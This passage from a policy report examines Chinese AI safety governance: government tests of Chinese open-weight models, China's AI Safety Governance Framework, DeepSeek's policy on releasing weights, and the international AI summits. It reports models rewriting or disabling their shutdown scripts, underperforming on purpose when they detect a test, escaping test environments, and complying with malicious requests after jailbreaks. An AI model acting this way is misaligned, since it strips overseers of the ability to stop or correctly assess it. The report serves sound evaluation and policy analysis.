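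The refusals depended heavily on wording. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on a flaw in a web browser's software, without mentioning a criminal purpose, and it refused none of them. Some compliance with such requests is unavoidable, since security engineers build the same kind of attacks to find out which flaws are urgent. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often than American ones. Z.ai published no results on safeguards, hijacking or hacking ability, so CAISI's scores cannot be compared with the developer's.

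The comparison with American models was also uneven. CAISI tested the closed American models with the protections in their public versions, including separate programs that screen for dangerous subjects, but ran the Chinese models without any such additions. This setup fairly reflects what users can get, because people who host the weights themselves have no screening unless they add it. However, it makes the results a less fair comparison of how carefully the companies trained their models.

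### Political answers

CAISI used a different kind of test for political content, with 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. iHLS reports that the pattern held in both English and Chinese. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so these answers came from the model itself, not from DeepSeek's keyword filters in China.

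In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, roughly the same share as R1-0528. It agreed with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

This difference between languages fits the aims of the review, which protects the public in mainland China and gives companies little reason to shape what readers elsewhere see. The difference may also be unintended, because models learn from published text, and text in Chinese contains more of the official account of events. CAISI's scores cannot separate deliberate training from the effect of the sources, so they are weaker evidence of what the CAC achieved than they may seem.

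### How far Chinese models are behind

Weak safeguards matter more in more capable models. If a model cannot write a working cyberattack, a failure to block requests for one does little harm.

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, from August 2025. The results differ mainly because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. V4 Pro did nearly as well as the best American model on competition mathematics (97 percent against 100 on one set of problems). On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust than DeepSeek's because DeepSeek could not have trained for a private test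 and CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses a statistical method from school testing. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

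The gap in hacking ability is narrower. UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on several longer exercises in which a model attacks a simulated network on its own. It concluded that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The table combines UK AISI's results with CAISI's.

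| Chinese model | Test | Closest American result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
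| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The range of 4 to 7 months strictly applies only to GLM-5.2. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises. It also warns that its results do not support conclusions about abilities other than hacking, so a four-month gap in cyberattacks does not imply the same gap in biology.

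A gap of months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that UK AISI had seen, and it cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will match them. The next strong Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, fell well short of them in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. In a test with 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, the best models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

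Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. Their simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a much harder target.

DeepSeek's low prices make repeated attack attempts practical. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its network exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could try about 70 times with DeepSeek's model for the price of one run with the American model, although extra attempts help only if the model can finish the attack at all.

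### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. It permanently gives up these options if it publishes the weights, as UK AISI points out. The CAC could take DeepSeek's chatbot offline in China, but the weights would remain on computers all over the world. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps against casual misuse, but a skilled user with the weights can often undo it. CAISI therefore regards its safeguard scores as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

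Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and a business can keep using the same version of a model even if the developer changes or withdraws it. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of UK AISI's. Neither the benefits nor the risks depend on the developer's nationality.

Kimi K3 shows how little time outside testers may have before a model's weights are published. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their assessment on 23 July. They could warn network defenders but had no authority to delay publication of the weights, which Moonshot has since released.

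### A weakness of Chinese review or of open models

DeepSeek's record suggests that China's review does not ensure that models resist dangerous misuse. Although the company had a filed service, its models complied with nearly every malicious request after a simple jailbreak. This is unsurprising, since the 31 risks in the national standard do not name cyberattacks or biological weapons. The result does not mean that DeepSeek cheated or that the reviewers were careless, because a model can give acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of the questions in a test bank and still comply with malicious requests after a jailbreak that the bank does not contain.

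There is also a good case that the problem lies with open models in general. The loss of control that UK AISI describes also follows when an American company publishes a model's weights, and the Interim Measures did not cause it. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, and a skilled user could try to remove its refusals just as with DeepSeek's models. On this view, complaints about Chinese safeguards are partly about open release, and a rule to address them would have to cover American developers as well.

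The evidence supports the criticism of China's review where ordinary users are concerned, and the criticism of open release where skilled attackers are concerned. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a website gets much further with R1 than with a model that resists it, and GLM-5.2's better results suggest that Chinese developers can improve on this without giving up open weights. TechRepublic's range of 5 to 12 percent for the American models also suggests that open-weight models can do better, if the range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model in CAISI's comparison group. An attacker who can retrain a model gains little from DeepSeek's weak refusals, because he can remove strong ones too. The useful check against such an attacker is to test the model's abilities with its refusals removed, before the developer publishes the weights. The CAC could demand this test from any developer that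 files a service, but it would also need a rule requiring the developer to wait for the result before publishing.

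## The AI Safety Governance Framework: severe risks in Chinese policy

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which is official Chinese guidance, has covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control since September 2024. China's national standard for generative AI does not name any of these risks. TC260, which also wrote the standard, prepares the Framework under the direction of the CAC and has published a new version every September. The Framework creates no legal duties. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, called the first version "non-binding yet helpful" and compared it with the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary.

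### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) describes loss of control as a future possibility, in which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. It is more concrete about misuse, warning that AI could help people without expert training design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could automatically find and exploit software flaws. It contains little about open models beyond the general point that a flaw in a base model can spread to models built on it.

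Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open weights, and perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI is trained on knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. The table shows what changed on three subjects.

| Subject | Warning in version 1.0 | Warning added in version 2.0 | Measure in version 2.0 |
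|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Non-experts could need less skill to make them | Terrorists could learn from AI systems that look up documents | Keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training |
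| Open models | Flaws in a base model could spread | Criminals could more easily train "malicious models" | Assess more closely how flaws spread |

The measures do not always address the risks that the framework identifies. Keeping weapons data out of training, which TC260 had already recommended in version 1.0, limits what a model learns about weapons, but it does not stop a system from looking up the same information when a user asks, which is the route TC260 warns about in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer find the measure on open models unsatisfying, with good reason, because a developer can assess how flaws spread and still have no way to stop a criminal from retraining the model.

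Version 2.0 also has a method for grading risks by a system's intelligence and the nature and scale of its use. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. But one of the strongest proposals dates from version 1.0, in which TC260 recommended that the state register AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. The filing rules still contain no such threshold.

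### Version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The biggest change is in its treatment of loss of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that have already altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, performed badly on purpose when they recognised a test, or broken out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last example closely resembles a July 2026 incident in which agents that had escaped from OpenAI's control broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

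These reports cast doubt on the main safeguard of version 2.0, because an off switch is useful only if the AI system does not interfere with it. The drafters also warn that AI has begun to improve itself, and that humans might be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of the technology.

A separate section on cyberattacks describes three dangers. Unskilled attackers can carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. Defences that depend on fixed rules fall behind. And an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a system that is blocking that task. The third danger is hard to prevent by screening users, since no user has asked for an attack.

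TC260 now concedes that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards on open models, and that a developer cannot repair every copy. In the same passage it criticises closed models because their developers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. Both criticisms are fair. Making them together also suits Beijing, since most leading closed models are American and most leading Chinese models are open.

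Much of the new practical advice concerns agents. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary in South Korea's OhmyNews, an appendix recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve high-risk actions, and the operator should cancel an agent's credentials when the agent is retired. OhmyNews compares this to how a company manages its staff. It also reports that version 3.0 sorts risks into five levels.

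The Framework still covers much more than catastrophic risks. It also lists illegal content, unemployment and damage to cultural diversity, and it treats foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. It calls innovation and development the "first task" and the prevention of risk the starting point and goal of governance, wording that can support almost any balance between the two.

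### What the leadership has said

The Party's Third Plenum called for oversight to ensure the safety of AI two months before TC260 published version 1.0. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 included the same three items in version 3.0, so Xi's remarks reached the people who write technical guidance.

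The five-year plan for 2026–2030 puts more weight on growth. In October 2025, the Party's proposals for the plan called for using AI throughout the economy and for better laws, policies, norms of use and ethical rules to govern it. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave nearly the same list in September 2026 and said that Beijing put equal emphasis on development and security. In November, the planning agency promised to speed up work on a general AI law, which is so far the most specific safety-related commitment under the plan.

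Senior officials became more direct in 2026. In July Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. That warning applies to Chinese models as much as to American ones. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, focused on a foreign threat. He warned the same month that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and proposed stronger Chinese defences.

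None of these statements identifies a test that a model must pass or a level of danger at which its developer must stop.

### The companies' pledge and the safety association

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed the industry's AI safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek and Moonshot had just released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The signatories promised to red-team their models, or deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. But they set no common threshold at which a company would have to withhold a model.

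There is little public evidence of compliance with the pledge. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released in recent years. It found published safety-test results for only about 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026). Some of the 857 must predate the pledge, many may be small variants of other models, and a company can run tests without publishing them. Still, with so few results published, outsiders cannot confirm that companies are testing.

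Some companies have gone beyond testing. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities. This is a stronger protection than a refusal because a jailbreak cannot bring out a skill the model lacks, although someone with the weights could try to train the skill back in.

The China AI Safety & Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American institutes, is an alliance of existing institutions. It cannot require a company to submit a model or meet a pass mark. The Chinese tests with the most informative public results in 2026 came instead from individual organisations: Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI (which has offices in Beijing and Singapore) and Fangcun AI (a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University).

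### Red lines and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have tried to supply the thresholds that the companies' pledge lacks. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2025, is a voluntary guide with no signatories. It uses two kinds of limit. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A red line marks an intolerable risk. If a model crosses it, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

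Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied these limits to recent models from several countries. They tested seven areas:

- cyberattack
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs out of human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line on persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it on deception or self-replication. Chen and colleagues could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line on biology and chemistry, so their tests could not establish that the models were safe in the area where a single failure might do the most harm.

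In the February 2026 edition, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) covered five of these areas with harder tests, leaving out biology and chemistry as well as collusion. The laboratory helped to write the limits and ran the tests itself, so these reports show that Chinese researchers can test for severe risks, but not that companies wait for the results before a release.

### DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights

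DeepSeek gave the red lines a practical use on 3 December 2026, when it published a policy on severe risks that draws on version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes how it works. The company assesses each model separately on cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and compares it in each area with the strongest open model and with the global frontier:

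- If the model is below the strongest open model, DeepSeek may publish the weights.
- If it matches or exceeds that model, DeepSeek must do further analysis, add safeguards and obtain internal approval.
- If it reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek may not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is safely below the red lines.

The simulated network attack that the British and American institutes used in July illustrates the tiers, although DeepSeek has not said it would use this test. Kimi K3, an open model, reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. A new DeepSeek model would be in the lowest tier for cyberattack if it reached step 14, the middle tier if it reached step 20, and the highest tier if it reached step 29.

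Comparing a model with others makes sense for open weights, because a model adds little danger if a stronger one is already available to download. But it also means that the limits move. If another company published a model that reached step 25, DeepSeek could release one that reached step 24 from the lowest tier, even though such a model could do as much damage as before. The red lines are supposed to be fixed, but the company says they rest mainly on expert judgment, and it decides for itself whether the safety margin is large enough.

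The policy does address a problem with DeepSeek's earlier releases. A model approved for the company's own service no longer qualifies automatically for open release, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. DeepSeek must also test candidates for open release without the filters that protect its own service. This is close to the most important test for published weights, although a model with its filters off still has the refusals it learned in training.

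Two recent evaluations show why the distinction matters. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers an August version of its flagship model. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. ChinaTechNews reports that, in tests, the model rewrote its shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them. People who run the downloaded model themselves face something closer to the first figure. The behaviour appeared in scripted tests, as *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) points out, so neither figure estimates how often it happens in ordinary use.

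Fangcun AI tested a smaller DeepSeek model in October without money or special access from the company. After a warning that shutdown was near, the model disabled its shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent. The drop suggests that the model disabled the software mostly to finish its task, and that clear instructions can prevent much of this behavior. However, the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently outside tests.

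DeepSeek's policy is only days old, and no release has yet tested it. It also binds only one company, and *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the national-security risks from Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems.

### How serious official concern is

Many Chinese experts say that official thinking has changed. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the emphasis on human control in version 2.0 a "major leap", and wrote on the CAC's website that the Framework aims to protect humanity's long-term survival, China Daily reports. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Both men were writing to explain an official document, so they were unlikely to criticize it harshly. But the CAC chose to publish a commentary about human survival,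 which its work on censorship did not require.

The concern also appears outside commentary on the Framework. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) published a collection of papers on how terrorists and criminal groups could misuse frontier AI, after discussing the subject with American and European experts in Munich. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently.

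If Sheehan and Singer are right, the Framework is more than a diplomatic gesture. They point out that within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, and that some of those standards are now in force. They expect China to turn guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. They also think the Framework is mainly for a domestic audience, because TC260 launched version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later.

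Their best example is weaker than it looks, though, because the standards they cite as finished concern labels on AI-generated content, which serve the CAC's old interest in controlling information. These standards show that guidance can become law quickly when it suits what the regulator already does, but not that a warning about biological weapons will follow the same path.

The main reason for scepticism is that the framework imposes no duties. TC260's May 2026 guideline on AI ethics and safety also created no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*. Sheehan and Singer themselves accept that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, in words and in practice.

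Guidance can still influence companies. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls version 3.0 a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow. A company that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot also has some reason to follow it, though nobody outside the CAC can say how strong this pressure is.

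Much of the dispute is about why China still has no binding requirement to test for dangerous capabilities. One explanation is that the tests are not ready. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, admitted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. The state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026) likewise reports that AI is harder to test than older software. A regulator that took severe risks seriously might reasonably wait for better methods before making a test compulsory.

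The lack of a reliable test for biological weapons does not explain why the state has yet to register the largest AI systems, as TC260 proposed in 2024. Registration would require only a threshold for computing power and a form for companies to fill in. The CAC already runs two registers of AI services and algorithms, so the absence of a third after two years suggests that the proposal was not a priority.

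A binding duty seems closest for AI agents. In a May 2026 policy, the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk and called on developers to become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world.

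That standard would be good evidence of real concern if it required developers to test whether an agent shuts down when ordered, allowed almost no failures, and applied before a company published a model's weights. If it dealt mainly with identity checks, permissions and banned content, it would support the sceptics. Even a strict standard for agents would leave a gap, because a model can help someone make a pathogen by answering questions, without acting as an agent. Closing that gap would take a rule that developers test frontier models for this ability and report the results to the state before release.

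The CAC could also show concern about severe risks through its existing powers. Holding back a popular model because it was too good at hacking would be much stronger evidence of concern than a fourth version of the Framework. The government has accepted delay before, at least over political content, when Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the agency finished the Interim Measures.

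## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi: whether to invite China

In September 2023 the British government confirmed that it had invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, to be held at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November. News had just broken of alleged Chinese spying in Parliament, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had confronted China's premier, Li Qiang, at a G20 summit in India. According to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*, Foreign Secretary James Cleverly defended the invitation, saying that British policy was to protect the country's institutions, align with its partners, and engage with China where this served the national interest.

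Some of the strongest objections came from Sunak's own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that nobody could reasonably expect it to keep promises made at such a summit (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*). She also thought the government should have remembered its own decision to remove the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that engaging with China made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, another Conservative who wanted a tougher policy on China, called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted that China might learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out before talks had started.

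In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak answered his critics by saying that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

### What China attended and signed

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November and shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He called for international cooperation and more representation of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). He also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, interviewed in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), took the remark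 about rights as a reference to American restrictions on chip exports.

China, the United States and Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration that day, along with 25 other countries and the European Union. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintended, from the most capable models. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own policies in response. They also agreed that these policies might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That phrase suited both the United States and China, which insists on cyber sovereignty.

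China's part in the second day is less clear. Britain did not list China among the participants, and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that his ministry later told Reuters he had attended a senior meeting that day. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said beforehand that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. Reuters also noted that Wu ranked below the other participants.

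The second day produced a stronger agreement than the first. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the European Union recognised a growing role for governments in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. They planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, when they could do so securely. The United States and Britain joined, but China did not, and the Chinese ministry would not tell Reuters why.

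### The case for inclusion

If international rules leave out China, a leading AI developer, even people in countries that have adopted them can download a Chinese open-weight model that has never passed the agreed tests.

Such rules also give the companies that accept them a reason to race. Suppose American developers agreed to hold back each new model for three months of testing. The American government's testers put the best Chinese models they assessed in 2026 about six to eight months behind the frontier, so the delay would use up three-eighths to half of that lead. American companies would have strong grounds to ask for shorter tests or none. If Chinese developers accepted the same delay, the lead would stay roughly the same.

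This argument was weaker in 2023 than it is now. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told Henshall that China was one of the two major players in frontier AI, but also that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Baidu's chatbot even in Chinese. Britain was therefore inviting China partly because of what its companies might soon be able to do. Progress at DeepSeek and Moonshot has since shown that this was sensible.

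Rivals can cooperate before their relations improve. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 while they were bitter rivals. The comparison is useful, but it makes agreement on AI look more likely than it is. Both superpowers already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting them, whereas the United States is trying to slow China's progress in AI. It had tightened its chip controls two weeks before Bletchley, and Drexel thought that anyone who saw the summit as a rapprochement would "miss the forest for the trees".

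### The case against, and the replies

Espionage was the most topical worry. A commentary in the South China Morning Post cites a warning from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people. But a diplomatic summit offers little opportunity to steal an AI model, since delegates at an opening session mostly hear speeches they could watch online. The risk is greater in technical meetings, where experts might compare ways of testing AI models for skill at hacking or weapons design, because a detailed test can show an adversary which abilities to work on. Espionage is therefore a much stronger reason to exclude China from some technical meetings than from the summit as a whole.

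Inviting China might also make censorship and surveillance more respectable. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China used its advanced work on computer vision for surveillance at home, somewhat against the values it endorses in international agreements. The Bletchley Declaration lets each country make risk-based policies to suit its own laws, so Chinese officials could present their review of chatbots, including its political tests, as the kind of policy that democracies had approved. But the declaration also commits its signatories to protect human rights, which critics could cite in reply. China had also built its review system before the summit and would have kept it even without an invitation.

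Another objection is that a text China can sign will be weaker. Bletchley seems to support this, since the stronger agreement on testing came from the group without China. But that group also left out India and Brazil, and 11 parties, most of them American allies, can usually agree on more than 29 can. The later summits are a better test, and they suggest that weak texts have other causes.

Truss's complaint that China would not keep its promises is harder to answer, because the declaration contains no way to check anyone's conduct. Drexel added that American diplomats often accuse China of putting its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris. In October 2023, Andrew Yao and other Chinese academics had joined a call for tighter regulation. Drexel thought that if officials had approved it, they might be worried about advanced AI,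 or they might want to buy time for Chinese companies to catch up.

Supporters of inclusion can reply that nobody could check the American or British promises either, and that a country would gain very little by breaking a non-binding declaration. Both points are true, and they are reasons to invite China to talk, but they do not show that China would keep an agreement that required it to give something up. Any such agreement would need verification.

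Partial inclusion tries to meet the objections while keeping the benefits. At Bletchley, Britain included China in the opening session and the joint declaration but kept the testing agreement for a smaller group. This deals well with espionage and fairly well with the fear that including China would weaken the texts, since the smaller group can go further by itself. But it leaves the original problem unsolved, because China's absence as a developer matters most in testing. The arrangement also involved some pretence, as Britain would not publicly acknowledge that a Chinese vice minister was in the building for the second day's talks. Sunak was satisfied, and told reporters that both the people who had said Britain should not invite China and those who had said it would never get an agreement were wrong.

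### Seoul: China attends but does not sign

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three documents. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety science. These were the same parties that had made the testing agreement at Bletchley, including the United States and Britain but not China. The declaration calls for AI that will "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that is not in the Bletchley text and that the Chinese government would have found hard to accept.

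The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement, the most specific of the summit texts on severe risks. The ministers said a model could be dangerous if it could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight by deception or by copying itself. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

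The United States and Britain signed the ministerial statement, but China did not. China did attend in person and joined that day's safety discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign this statement.

The British announcement does not explain China's absence from the list. Democratic values cannot be the reason, because the ministerial statement does not mention them and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both signed it. A likelier obstacle is the passage in which governments recognise their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own countries. China's review did not test for severe risks, and Beijing may not have wanted foreigners to judge whether its evaluations were credible. The statement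 also shows that a large and politically mixed group of governments could agree on a stronger text, so the options at Bletchley were not limited to inviting a few democracies or accepting a weak declaration.

### The Seoul company commitments

Sixteen companies made their own voluntary commitments at Seoul. The only Chinese company was Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The UK government announced at the time that the companies had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Each was to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework explaining its methods before the Paris summit in February 2025.

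MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined shortly before that deadline, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. This brought the total to twenty. The promise to publish is one of the few made at these summits that outsiders can check. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, checked whether the companies had kept it. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve of the twenty had published a policy by December 2025, and none of the twelve was Chinese.

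This record partly supports those who doubted Chinese promises. But Mistral of France and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were also missing from METR's list, so signing did not reliably predict conduct outside China either. Most of the companies that published policies were American, and several, including Anthropic and OpenAI, already had them when they signed. DeepSeek did not sign, but its policy on severe risks comes closer to the Seoul commitments than anything the Chinese signatories had published by the end of 2025.

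### The network of safety institutes

The annex to the Seoul Declaration also led to an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members aim to agree on technical methods. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists their priorities, which include sharing research on the risks of advanced systems and developing common ways to test them. The members have also run joint tests of models. Shared methods matter because two institutes can reach different conclusions about the same model's danger if they word their test questions differently.

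China has been outside the network from the start. It had not joined the Seoul annex and had no national institute to send at the time. Neither obstacle was decisive. Kenya became a member without having joined the annex, and in 2025 the China AI Safety & Development Association took on the role of a national institute, at least in form. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association's launch as a bid for "a seat at the table".

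The remaining obstacle is political. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, warns in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government to the network. The paper discusses having several levels of membership, so that affiliates and observers could contribute without belonging to the core. China could then join work on designing fair tests while the core members kept their most sensitive methods private.

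China was still excluded from the international network of AI safety institutes in December 2025, when UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members had just renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and had made Britain its coordinator.

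Even with China excluded from the network, the British and American institutes can download open-weight Chinese models and test them without anyone's permission. Exclusion does more to limit the network's contact with Chinese testers. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs its own tests for deception and self-replication, and if its methods and the network's diverge, governments negotiating a future agreement would have to start by arguing over what the results mean. Chinese membership would give the network little influence over Chinese companies, because the Chinese association has no power over them.

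### Paris: China signs, the United States and Britain refuse

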